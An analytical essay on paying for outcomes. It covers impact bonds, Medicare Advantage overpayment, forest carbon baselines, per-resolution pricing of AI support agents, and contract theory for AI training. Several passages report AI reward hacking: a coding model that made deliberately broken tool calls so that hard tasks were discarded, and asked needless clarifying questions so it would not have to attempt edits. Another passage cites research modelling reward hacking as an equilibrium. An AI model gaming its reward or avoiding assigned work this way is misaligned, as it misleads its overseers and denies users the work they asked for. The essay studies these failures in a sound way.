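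Dixon reviewed published evaluations of 25 British bonds. One group of bonds funded work with young people at risk of leaving education without a job. Many of the investors and intermediaries in this group saw some selection of participants as "perfectly legitimate" and an economic necessity, and providers reluctantly went along with it. A separate comparison found no evidence that these young people did better than a matched group. In a project for homeless young people, some participants felt "shelved" once they had achieved every outcome the contract paid for.

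Most people interviewed about the homelessness projects insisted that the payments had not distracted them from their clients' needs, and providers elsewhere worried that seeming to choose easy cases would damage their reputation. These accounts come from people with a stake in the projects, so they show that selection and parking happened but not how often. One charity, which worked on loneliness in Worcestershire, avoided the problem by refusing to let its own pay depend on results.

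### When the baseline is a prediction

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a coached client without coaching. An office that pays for the difference coaching makes to each client therefore has to predict that baseline from the client's records. Waiting until month 24 doesn't help, because finding out whether a client has a job doesn't show whether she would have had one anyway. Even a contract that pays only for realized outcomes relies on a forecast if it subtracts such a baseline.

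Suppose half the hard clients have a relative who might give them work, but the office's files don't record this. The files show only that hard clients have a 20% chance on average, so the office uses 20% as the baseline for all of them.

| Hard clients | Chance of work alone | Chance with coaching | Real gain per 100 clients | Gain the office pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With such a relative | 30% | 40% | 10 | 20 |
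| Without one | 10% | 30% | 20 | 10 |

Across all hard clients, the payment is right on average, at 15 jobs per 100. But the firm earns twice as much from the clients who gain half as much, and it can find out who they are in a first conversation. In general, the expected payment for a client is

real effect + (true baseline − predicted baseline),

so the firm profits from anyone whose prospects the office underestimates.

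The firm may also be able to lower the prediction by recording an easy client as a hard one. If this drops her predicted baseline from 80% to 20%, the firm receives a payment of 0.62 for a real gain of 0.02.

### Health plans and predicted costs

Medicare Advantage, which lets Americans receive their Medicare benefits through a private plan, covered about 35 million people in 2025. Medicare pays the plan a fixed amount for each person, based on a prediction of what Medicare would have spent covering that person itself, and the plan keeps what it doesn't spend. A plan can therefore profit by providing care more efficiently or by attracting people who would have cost less than predicted anyway.

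Before 2004, the prediction relied mainly on facts such as age and sex and explained about 1% of the variation in spending. A new formula then added more than 70 disease conditions and explained 11%. In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues use an example to show how a better prediction can still increase overpayment. In their example, a third of people are healthy and cost 5, a third have cancer in remission and cost 6, and a third are having chemotherapy and cost 13.

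With a single price, Medicare pays the average of 8 for everyone, and a plan that attracts only healthy people receives 3 more than each one costs. With a separate price for cancer, Medicare pays 5 for a healthy person and 9.5 for anyone with cancer. The plan then receives no surplus for healthy people, but it receives 3.5 more than each person in remission costs. Attracting a healthy person costs the plan 1 and attracting someone in remission costs it 2, so its profit per person falls from 2 to 1.5 while Medicare's overpayment rises from 3 to 3.5.

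Plans have more room for such selection among people with higher predicted costs, because costs vary more among sicker people. Brown and colleagues estimate that a plan could receive at most $3,500 too much for someone with half the average predicted cost. If it avoided the costliest tenth of people with twice the average predicted cost, it would receive over $5,000 too much for each of the rest.

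They found that people who joined private plans after 2004 had higher predicted costs than earlier joiners but lower actual costs for a given prediction, and they found no evidence that overpayments fell. Newhouse (2015), in *How Much Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?*, used a much larger data set covering 2001 to 2010 and concluded instead that the changes markedly reduced selection. Newhouse, Huang and Price (2012) had attributed reduced selection to the new formula and to a rule that stopped people from leaving their plan in any month they liked.

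The second view is more convincing for that period because its data set is larger, but selection can still be expensive even after it falls substantially. The USC Schaeffer Center examined 16.9 million people who switched to private plans and found that they had cost less than others with similar risk factors. It estimated that the overpayment for 2023 was at least $75 billion, while MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimated $27 billion.

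MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14%) more on people in Medicare Advantage plans in 2026 than it would if they were in the traditional programme. Selection accounts for $57 billion of this. Another $22 billion comes from coding, as plans record more diagnoses for the same patients, which raises the patients' predicted costs. Without these two effects, the plans would cost Medicare about $3 billion less than the traditional programme. The previous year's projection was 20%, and MedPAC attributes the fall mainly to a revised formula that reduces the effect of coding, and also to newer data.

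The newest official estimate is in the Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance, 2026 to 2036* (July 2026), which finds that federal spending on a person rises by roughly 15% if she switches to a private Medicare plan. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026) calculates that this would total about $1 trillion over ten years. The same report says average spending per person will be only 5% to 10% higher in private plans, but that comparison understates the overpayment because the plans' members tend to be healthier.

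The industry disputes these figures. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which leaders of the agency that runs Medicare estimate the difference in coding at 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC's figure is about 4% after a correction required by law. In September, MedPAC's chair defended the commission's work at an insurer lobby event (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*). Even if the lower coding figure is right, it would not change the three-quarters of MedPAC's total that comes from selection.

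MedPAC counts selection whatever its cause. Selection can occur without a plan picking anyone, for example if people who rarely use medical care prefer private plans. An AI job coach might likewise attract people who are comfortable with software and would have found work anyway. The office would then overpay the firm even if neither the firm nor the agent had tried to select anyone.

### AI agents that avoid tasks

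During training, the developer usually decides which tasks an agent gets. For Composer 2.5, a coding model, Cursor selected and created harder tasks as training went on, so the model couldn't fill its record with easy ones. But an agent can still avoid a task it has been given by stopping early, handing it back or putting off the difficult part.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, saw cream-skimming when it trained its Composer model on the responses of live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model used a tool, such as a file reader, incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them.

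Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0. A task with a 35% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, so the agent does better by making a broken call, which gets the attempt discarded and scores 0. Each failure makes the agent less likely to attempt such a task normally next time, but nothing discourages broken calls. The researchers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

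Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The researchers didn't want to eliminate questions, which are useful when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged asking too often, and without a correction the model would have edited less and less. The researchers noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

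Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users want their work done. These cases only partly support this argument. A reward based on real use taught the model to avoid tasks, and staff had to watch for the second problem separately. This is one company's account of one product, but other developers could easily make the same mistake of leaving some attempts out of the score.

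The employment office could make the same mistake. If it leaves clients who stop replying out of its figures, the coach scores better when clients with poor prospects stop replying, and training may reinforce whatever the coach does to discourage them.

People also abandon work that is going badly. Kohli and colleagues warn that a provider under a social impact bond has a strong incentive to stop the service once it expects failure. They want the contract to set out an orderly process for ending the arrangement.

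### Removing the choice of cases

The office can remove most of the incentive to choose easy clients by fixing the group in advance and counting everyone in it, including people the firm never coaches. In the opening example, it would pay for jobs among all 200 clients. The firm then earns 102 if it coaches the easy clients and 115 if it coaches the hard ones, a gap equal to the difference in jobs the coaching creates. The office doesn't have to predict a baseline for each client, because it can subtract a flat amount, such as 100, to avoid paying for jobs that people would have found anyway. An error in that amount changes what the firm earns but not which clients it gains most by helping.

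According to Dixon, the Peterborough scheme included all eligible offenders and counted every reconviction. If it had counted only whether a person reoffended, the provider would have had no financial reason to keep helping them after their first new offence.

The drawback of a fixed group is that the clients nobody coaches add noise to the total. Luck alone would typically move the total for the 200 clients by about six jobs in either direction, nearly half the gap between the best and worst choices. A recession could move it much further, and the firm would lose money through no fault of its own.

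Random assignment accounts for the recession by giving the office a comparison group that faces the same economy. The office draws lots to decide which clients get the coach, then pays for the difference between the two groups. It has to count everyone it assigned to the coach, whether or not they took part, because otherwise the firm could improve its figures by discouraging hard clients from turning up. In the US job training trial, 41% of the men and 37% of the women assigned to the programme never took part.

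The office can still work out the coach's effect on the clients who used it. If 60% of the assigned clients used the coach and the whole assigned group did 9 points better, the effect on users was 9/0.6 = 15 points, as long as being assigned had no effect on the clients who didn't use it.

Lotteries leave some people without help, and they produce clear results only with enough clients. By the standard calculation, the office needs about 135 hard clients in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 35%, but about 6,000 easy clients in each group to detect a rise from 80% to 82%.

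In AI training, a measured comparison can be much easier to get. When the algorithm scores each attempt against others at the same task, an easy task gives no advantage, because the other attempts score well too. This doesn't work for a real client, who can't go through the same two years several times. It also doesn't stop an agent from giving up, because a discarded or neutral attempt still scores above the average when the other attempts fail.

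Counting refusals as failures removes the incentive to refuse hard tasks. If refusing scores −1, the agent does better by trying even a task with an expected score of −0.30. But the rule also penalizes correct refusals. Suppose coaching would lower a client's chance of finding work from 50% to 40%, perhaps because she needs medical treatment before she starts looking. Coaching her has an expected score of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which still beats −1, so the agent learns to coach her anyway.

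A better rule would keep the refused client in the count and score her outcome. Refusing her is then worth 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, so the agent scores higher by refusing. For an ordinary hard client, refusing is worth 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 and coaching is worth −0.30, so the agent scores higher by coaching.

The equivalent for a coding agent is to score the finished job, including any work done after a clarifying question. The question would then earn credit only if it led to better code. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce more feedback of this kind, because users will return less often and judge a complete result.

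## Disputes over who decides whether the outcome was achieved

When an employment office pays for the difference a coach makes, someone has to choose the baseline, and the people who know enough to choose it often benefit from setting it a particular way. The best-known dispute over such a choice arose from a preschool bond in Utah.

### The Utah preschool bond

In 2013, Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to lend up to $7 million to expand preschool for children from low-income families. Their idea was that good preschool would keep some children out of special education, and that the money saved would repay the loan. The scheme worked like this:

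1. Children starting preschool took the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, in which a child hears a word and points to the matching picture.
2. The scheme counted anyone who scored 70 or below, two standard deviations under the average, as likely to need special education.
3. Schools later recorded which of these children received it.
4. For each one who did not, the investors received most of a year's cost of basic special education, roughly $2,500.

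Of the 595 children in the first year, 110 were four-year-olds who had scored low enough to count. Only one of them used special education in kindergarten, and the investors received about $267,000.

The dispute was over the assumption that all 110 children would have needed special education without the programme, not over whether 109 of them had avoided it. Nathaniel Popper of the New York Times consulted nine early-education experts for *Success Metrics Questioned in School Program Funded by Goldman* (2015). They pointed out that even well-funded preschools had cut the need for special education by half at most, and usually by 10% or 20%, whereas this one appeared to have cut it by 99%. The children also took the vocabulary test in English, although many spoke another language at home, so a low score could simply mean that a child was still learning English.

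If the programme halved the need for special education, as the best earlier ones did, then the one child who went into it implies that only two of the 110 would have needed it without the programme. A count of one is too small for a reliable estimate, but even with a much more generous baseline of 20, the programme would have spared only 19 children, at about $14,000 each instead of the $2,450 that the investors' figures imply.

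The bond's backers replied that earlier classes in the same school district had shown the same pattern, and that the price covered only the cheapest kind of special education. The second point is fair, but it affects the value of each avoided case, not the number of cases. The first doesn't help much, because those earlier classes had attended the preschool too. Their records would look the same whether the programme was excellent or the test was useless. The district could have distinguished the two by giving the test to similar children who had no preschool place and counting how many later needed special education.

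### Credits for trees that would have stood anyway

Buyers of forest carbon credits rely on the same kind of prediction. A project protects a threatened forest and earns one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it keeps out of the air. Satellites can show how much forest disappeared, but the number of credits also depends on how much would have disappeared without the project. For years Verra, the largest certifier, had rules that let developers predict this themselves from past deforestation in a reference region.

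West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, re-examined 26 forest carbon-offset projects in six countries. They compared each with a weighted mix of places that had no project but had been losing forest in a similar way. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 with enough published information, real reductions amounted to about 6% of the 89 million credits developers had expected by 2020.

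Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022) had reached a result more favorable to the projects in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*. They matched small plots in 40 projects with similar plots outside and found 47% less deforestation inside the projects in the first five years.

Both findings can be right. Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares without protection. It would actually have lost 300, and with protection it loses 150. The project has halved deforestation and saved 150 hectares, but it earns credits for 850.

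Verra objected that comparison areas chosen by a general formula miss the local causes of deforestation. Mitchard and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, also criticised the West study's satellite data and choice of comparison areas. These are reasonable objections to the exact figure of 6%, since the study's baseline is also an estimate, but its researchers weren't selling credits. Verra changed its rules in 2023, and its new method starts from a deforestation forecast for a whole region and gives each project a share according to local risk. Project developers no longer make the forecast, though it may still be wrong.

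### Why five European bonds gave up causal measurement

Peterborough's bond used a comparison group instead of a predicted baseline, and investors and governments elsewhere said they wanted that kind of evidence too. In *Why is impact measurement abandoned in practice?*, Hevenstone, Fraser and colleagues (2023) followed five employment bonds in Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. In all five, the parties named better evidence as a reason for using a bond and evaluators pressed for causal estimates, but none of the bonds produced a sound one.

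The Swiss bond came closest to a proper trial. The government planned to assign refugees at random, then cancelled the experiment and enrolled the control group in the programme. The evaluator proposed a comparison using administrative records instead, but the commissioners turned it down. Enrolling the control group helped the bond towards its target of serving at least 120 people and made its fixed employment targets easier to reach. The parties also dropped targets for subsidised jobs after employers showed no interest in them. Hevenstone and colleagues calculate that the programme would not have counted as a success without these changes.

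In Germany, investors would earn 1% a year if 20 young people found work, training or education, and lose their whole investment if only 19 did. The provider stopped recruiting once it had 20. One investor thought a comparison group was unnecessary because such disadvantaged young people would surely have found nothing on their own, the same assumption made in Utah. In Britain, the central government cancelled a planned evaluation because, according to the evaluator, it thought the data would be too hard to get. The government already owned the records and had the participants' signed consent to link them.

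For the first Dutch bond, a local company fitted a statistical model to 40 years of benefit records, and an auditor used it to predict how long each participant would have stayed on benefits. Because of a mathematical error, the auditor's reports predicted 1,390 days for one type of participant, when the correct calculation gave 80. Nobody involved noticed the mistake, which may have guaranteed the maximum payment. The company had warned about the model's other weaknesses, but the officials accepted them because they wanted to get started.

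The second Dutch bond used a real control group, but its members were easier to employ than the participants, and nobody adjusted for this. The comparison therefore understated the programme's effect, but it still showed a large fall in time on benefits. The municipality ended the programme early anyway, mainly because the local economy had improved and the municipality was referring few suitable people.

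Cost and difficulty explain only part of this record. Many of the people interviewed believed in the bond as a way of reforming public services and didn't want one bad result to discredit it. They also expected to work together again and wanted to avoid embarrassing each other. An investor in the second Dutch bond said of the typical politician that "he's [sic] there to sell success". In Britain, the bond also brought national money to a council facing deep cuts, which made it attractive whether or not it worked.

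Hevenstone and colleagues contacted 39 European employment bonds, and 29 refused to take part. The five that remained were probably more interested in evidence than most, so the typical bond may be worse. The researchers suggest evaluating programmes where neither money nor reputations depend on the answer. This would remove the motive to avoid measurement, though they admit that nobody might then pay for the evaluations or act on them.

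In *At a cost*, Demuynck and Van Dooren (2023) reviewed the empirical research on social impact bonds and found eight risks to public accountability. Trouble in negotiations came up most often, in 16 articles. Providers and investors helped write the terms, and some replaced a government's proposals with easier goals or with measures that suited them. Other risks included missing data, results the parties kept from the public, and contracts too complicated for officials to follow. In a London homelessness bond, senior council staff didn't know the interest rate. An Essex bond paid investors for keeping children out of care at a time when fewer children were entering care nationwide.

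A government could try to prevent these disputes by fixing the goals, the target group and the measure before it involves anyone else. Demuynck and Van Dooren warn that such safeguards are expensive. In Austria, the public commissioner kept firm control of its first bond, but the negotiations took two years. Tighter rules also make the investment less attractive, so a government that adopts them may find no one to fund the bond.

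### AI agents sold by result

Sellers of AI agents now offer contracts of this kind on a much larger scale and for much smaller sums. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had begun to let some major customers pay only for completed tasks, such as handling a customer support request. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* reported that the terms, customers and prices were unknown at the end of that month. According to 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：OpenAI试水效果定价* (2026), a Chinese market commentary, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since said that the company is testing prices based on business results.

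Customer support adopted this pricing first because a resolved request looks easy to define. Intercom charges 99 cents for each request its agent, Fin, resolves. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, announced plans in November that replace charges per user with an "Outcome Budget". Customers pay for "eligible issues resolved and business work completed", according to *Zendesk launches outcome AI platform with new pricing* (Mitchell, 2026). Zendesk itself evaluates each outcome for quality and completeness.

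Zendesk's help pages describe how it has classified conversations since May 2026. If the customer doesn't follow up for 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If the model decides that it did, Zendesk calls the case a "verified resolution" and bills for it. Otherwise, the case becomes a "contained resolution", which is free. Cases that pass to a human are also free.

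This is stricter than the rules Zendesk introduced in 2024. At that time, the AI checked only whether the bot's response was relevant, and some automatic email replies counted as resolutions if nobody answered within 72 hours. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one customer complained that in about 60% of its "automated resolutions" the client had simply left the conversation.

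Intercom's definition relies more directly on the customer's silence. Intercom charges when a customer confirms that Fin's answer helped or doesn't ask for more help, according to Stripe, the payments company that handles the billing. Intercom had told client companies at an event that it would not charge if an employee replied after Fin. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom's staff withdrew this and said that only a further request from the customer prevents the charge. So a company can still pay for a wrong answer from Fin if an employee corrects it before the customer writes back.

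| Seller | Silence before the case counts | Further check | If the customer comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zendesk | 72 hours | A language model reads the conversation | A request for more help within 72 hours prevents the charge |
| Intercom | 24 hours, by a user's account | None in the billing rule | Intercom deducts the charge if the same conversation reopens |
| SparrowDesk | 24 hours | None for an "assumed" resolution | A question within 24 hours prevents the charge |

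The Intercom waiting period comes from a user's summary in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, and the last row comes from the help page of SparrowDesk, a smaller seller.

Customers may stop replying because they have the answer or because they have given up, so silence doesn't show whether the problem was solved. Even an explicit confirmation can be doubtful. In *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, aestandante complained that Fin was closing chats too early, and Intercom's support staff explained that a reply like "ok thanks" can count as a confirmed resolution. But people also say that to end a useless conversation.

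Zendesk's language model can detect an evasive or irrelevant answer, which a customer's silence alone would not reveal. But the model evaluates only the text. If the agent promises a refund that takes a week to arrive, the model has to judge the promise before anyone knows whether the customer will get the money. The shoppers who rated a chatbot before learning what they had bought also judged it without knowing the outcome. Zendesk describes its charge as payment for a realized outcome, but it bills on an early signal and the model's judgment.

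A seller can also use one definition for its bills and another for its advertised success rate. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the automation rate has included contained resolutions as well as verified ones since May. If 1,000 conversations include 400 verified resolutions and 200 contained ones, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60% with no change in what the agent did or what the customer pays. The meaning of Zendesk's claim that its new platform can automate up to 84% of requests therefore depends on which cases it counts.

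### Who can object to a charge

Zendesk, the seller, checks whether the outcome was achieved. The buyer's administrators can trace each charge to a conversation and read why that conversation was classified as it was. Zendesk refers questions to the buyer's account representative or to its own customer support, so a buyer who disagrees has to persuade Zendesk.

Intercom later deducts the charge for a conversation if the customer reopens it, and users report that it does so even when the customer returns in the next billing period. But the deduction applies only if the customer returns to the same conversation. It misses people who read Fin's answer, decide it didn't help, and send an email three days later, a case a user raised in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). Customers also disagree about the current rule. Trevor, a user, wrote in 2025 that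 Intercom had promised on a call not to charge if the same person reached a human within 24 hours on any ticket, but others in the thread disputed this.

Each charge is near a dollar, so nobody will spend ten minutes contesting one. A buyer could check a random sample instead. Suppose that in one month 1,000 customers go silent and the agent has helped 700 of them. The seller's model correctly marks 95% of those 700 as resolved, but it also marks 30% of the other 300 as resolved. The seller then bills for 665 + 90 = 755 cases, and 12% of them are failures. If the buyer reaches 200 of the billed customers and asks whether the problem is gone, about 24 should say no, and the estimated failure rate will usually be within 5 percentage points of the truth. The parties could agree in advance to reduce the whole bill by the share of failures found in the sample. Customers who gave up may be the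 least likely to answer the buyer's call, so the buyer should also look for their names in its email and phone records.

Such checks still don't show what would have happened without the agent. Some customers would have found the answer on the company's website, but a company that pays per resolution pays full price for them too. Zendesk advises buyers and sellers to agree on a starting baseline and a measurement period as well as the result. This agreement matters more when the price depends on savings. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* notes that it may be hard to tell whether the savings came from the buyer's own efforts.

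The definitions are also widening. *What is Autonomous Resolution?*, published by the competing seller My AskAI, quotes a newer Fin definition under which a planned handoff to a human can count as an outcome. A handoff may be what the buyer wanted, but the agent can always make one, so a buyer who pays for handoffs needs a rule about when they are appropriate.

### What people would argue about at the employment office

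If the office pays only for jobs held at month 24, it will argue with the firm over measurement. They may disagree about whether occasional work counts or who should trace a client who has moved. Tax records or an employer's letter can settle most of these cases, and an outsider can understand the evidence. If the office subtracts a predicted baseline, the two will also argue over the prediction, which an employer's letter can't settle.

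A firm paid on the week-6 forecast will argue about the model from the start. It may say that past clients were different or that the model leaves out a kind of help the firm gives. Few people can judge such claims, and the Dutch error shows that a serious mistake can persist even when everyone involved has access to the figures. One client's result can't settle the dispute either, because it takes about 200 known outcomes to show that forecasts are 10 points too high. Both sides should therefore agree at the outset on how they will test the model and who pays if it fails.

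When the reward depends on an overseer's judgement, the parties can dispute who should have that authority. If an adviser rejects the coach's advice, the firm can say that the adviser is wrong, but under MONA the client's later success can't change the reward. The office can ask a second adviser to rate the same advice without seeing the first rating. Frequent disagreement would show that the ratings are unreliable, but agreement might only mean that both advisers made the same mistake. The firm will care a great deal about who appoints the advisers. Zendesk's customers have accepted an overseer that the seller appoints, but few employment offices would accept one when spending public money.

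If the office pays on the forecast and settles later, it faces the first two arguments in turn. The second can correct the first, provided the parties still trust the month-24 records. But a firm that has already spent its week-6 payment has a strong reason to dispute any record that would require it to repay the money.

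## Which lessons from contracts with people apply to AI agents

Most lessons from contracts with people apply directly to a firm that trains a model, because the firm can go to court over its pay and turn down the next contract if it dislikes the terms. The model can't do either, so these lessons apply to it only if they don't require the agent to have money, dislike work or have a choice about accepting the terms.

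### What contract theory assumes

Economists call the party who wants work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. The principal sees the outcome but not what the agent did, so it ties pay to the outcome. The agent bears the cost of the work and can always choose an action that costs nothing, which amounts to refusing the job. Payments to the agent can't be negative, a rule called limited liability. Many models also assume that the agent dislikes risk and wants extra pay for bearing it.

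Limited liability, which means the agent can't be made to pay the principal, costs the principal money. In one example, careful work costs the agent 2 and has a 5/6 chance of producing an outcome worth 7 to the principal. Cheaper work costs the agent 1 and has a 1/2 chance of producing it. Otherwise the outcome is worth 1. The best contract pays the agent 3 for the good outcome and nothing for the other. Careful work then earns the agent 2.5 on average, which is just enough to leave it as well off as cheaper work would, and the principal keeps 3.5. If the agent could afford a loss, the principal could charge it 4 in advance and let it keep the whole outcome, which would leave the principal with 4.

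### Why strong pay for one task can hurt another

Most jobs involve several tasks that compete for attention. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose a job adviser will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them. The value of her day is the hours she spends on careful advice multiplied by the hours she spends finding interviews. The office can count the interviews, but nobody can measure the careful advice. On a fixed wage she agrees to spend four hours on each, and the day is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If the office adds a bonus for interviews, she earns most by spending all her time on them. Even if the bonus persuades her to work ten hours,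 the day is worth 10 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in cases like this, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk.

When the bonus displaces only some of the unmeasured work, their formula for the best bonus per hour of measured work is

(v₁ − k·v₂) / (1 + r·σ²·c).

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values of an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work, and k is the unmeasured time lost for each measured hour gained. The agent's dislike of risk is r, the noise in the measure is σ², and c is how much the bonus must rise to get one more measured hour. If v₁ is 10, v₂ is 15 and k is 0.5, an agent who doesn't mind risk should get a bonus of 2.5 per measured hour instead of 10. If r·σ²·c is 1.5, the bonus falls to 1. If k is two-thirds, the best bonus is zero, however accurately the office counts interviews.

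The argument for weak incentives assumes that the agent will do some of the unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. An adviser who works only for a bonus, for example, would give no advice on a fixed wage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. The principal can restrict the activities that compete for the agent's time, or it can put the measurable tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another. Splitting the tasks is easy with software. An employment office could have one model search for vacancies, trained on whether the vacancies are real and suitable, and another give advice, trained on an adviser's approval.

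### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a badly specified reward to a contract with gaps. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. AI designers face similar limits, such as not knowing how to turn some qualities into a reward.

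In their example, a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase that appears in its path because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law, custom and her reputation fill gaps in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult such norms too. Language models have since learned much about these norms from text, but knowing a norm may not be enough. Even if the careless coach knew that its interviews were pointless, training would still reinforce booking them.

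Economics offers two contrasting lessons for rewarding AI agents. The first follows Holmstrom and Milgrom: a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could give it, because they can't reward courtesy to other drivers as reliably. The second is to "sell the firm" to the agent by rewarding it for wider results. A photo-tagging system, for instance, might earn rewards for the social network's growth and good publicity as well as for correct tags. But such results arrive late and depend on many other decisions, so rewarding them brings back the problems of delay and credit assignment.

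Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the multitask argument into a model of AI training. In the model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. A measured quality gets the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one gets (1 − λ)w, where w is the quality's real importance, r is its weight in the reward, and λ is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose a measured and an unmeasured quality matter equally, with w = 1 for both, r = 1 for the measured one, and λ = 0.8. Their weights are then 1 and 0.2. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 96% of its effort into the measured quality, although an even split would be best.

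Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because evaluators also have to check how the tools work together. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. They leave experiments to future work, and they accept that effort on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one. Still, their account fits the test-writing experiment in *MONA*, where the tests presumably stayed useful only because of the model's existing habits.

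Weakening an incentive works differently in training, however. Some algorithms subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide the result by the group's spread, so halving every reward has no effect. To weaken the incentive, a developer has to give the measured task less weight relative to other rewards, train for fewer rounds, or penalize the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour.

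### Whether the analogy holds

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, recommend treating AI as a strategic, rational player and paying it for performance. They acknowledge that this partly conflates AI agents with the companies that provide them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) also calls for research on contracts, audits and reputation systems that would keep groups of AI agents working for their principal.

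Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, object to economic models that treat AI agents as if they were people. They accept that language models often behave like the agents in economics textbooks, but point out that researchers disagree about whether the models have stable preferences. They also cite tests in which the best model of 2024 did only 33% better than guessing at strategic economic reasoning. That result is too old to count for much now. Their broader point, that developers can't be sure what a model is optimizing, doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

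The economist Robin Hanson thinks that anyone who predicts disaster from delegating to AI should explain why it would differ so much from the cases economists have studied with principal-agent theory. Critics answer that most models in that theory assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they leave out the unforeseen actions that would cause such a disaster. Hanson replies that people can complain about the assumptions of any theory. He is right that unrealistic assumptions don't make a theory useless, but a model that excludes unforeseen actions can't be used to show that they are unlikely to cause harm.

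Legal and political objections to the contract analogy concern its remedies more than its diagnosis of the problems. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, finds familiar problems of hidden information and ambiguous instructions in AI agents. But the law requires human agents to disclose important facts they know, and nobody can yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) uses the contract analogy but also presents the opposing view that it hides a political question about who should choose the goals. The arguments over baselines in impact bonds suggest that precise wording won't settle this question.

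### Where a trained model differs from a contractor

The standard assumptions fit the firm that sells the agent much better than the model.

| Assumption | Firm selling the agent | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes risk | Often, especially if it is small | No clear counterpart |
| Bears the cost of effort | Pays for computing and staff | Only if the reward includes a charge for it |
| Can refuse | Can turn down the contract | Can't decline training, but can learn to avoid tasks |
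| Can't repay without limit | Can go bankrupt | Can receive any negative reward |
| Has tasks that compete | Yes | Yes |

A model doesn't bargain for its training reward. The reward changes the model, sometimes in ways that no contract would change a person. Hadfield and Koh mention a language model that was trained to write insecure code and then, when asked about marital troubles, suggested hiring an assassin. Paying a programmer for careless code might produce more careless code, but it wouldn't lead the programmer to give advice like that. Developers therefore have to check how a model behaves on tasks very different from the one they reward.

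Language models can also respond to incentives described in words, which is closer to an ordinary contract. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models choosing among contracts preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust. But in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models broke their agreements when it was convenient, so a promise in a prompt is a poor substitute for enforcement.

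Stored records and reruns remove some of the hidden action that makes contracts difficult. A developer can store every message the coach sends and replay a case with one fact changed, as *MONA* did with nationality. It can also easily assign cases at random, which prevents selection bias. Neither replays nor random assignment shows how a real client's next two years would have gone with different advice, and people with a complete record of the coach's actions may still be unsure whether those actions were wise.

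An AI agent in training also tries far more strategies than a person would, including ones nobody has thought of. Dütting and colleagues describe work by the economist Gabriel Carroll on contracts for a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions. Suppose the office knows that honest coaching is worth 100 to it and costs the firm 16. If the office pays 40% of the value, honest coaching earns the firm 40 − 16 = 24. The firm will switch only to something that earns it at least 24, so the alternative must be worth at least 24/0.4 = 60 to the office. The office keeps 60% of that value, so it gets at least 36 whatever else the firm could do, and no other contract guarantees it more.

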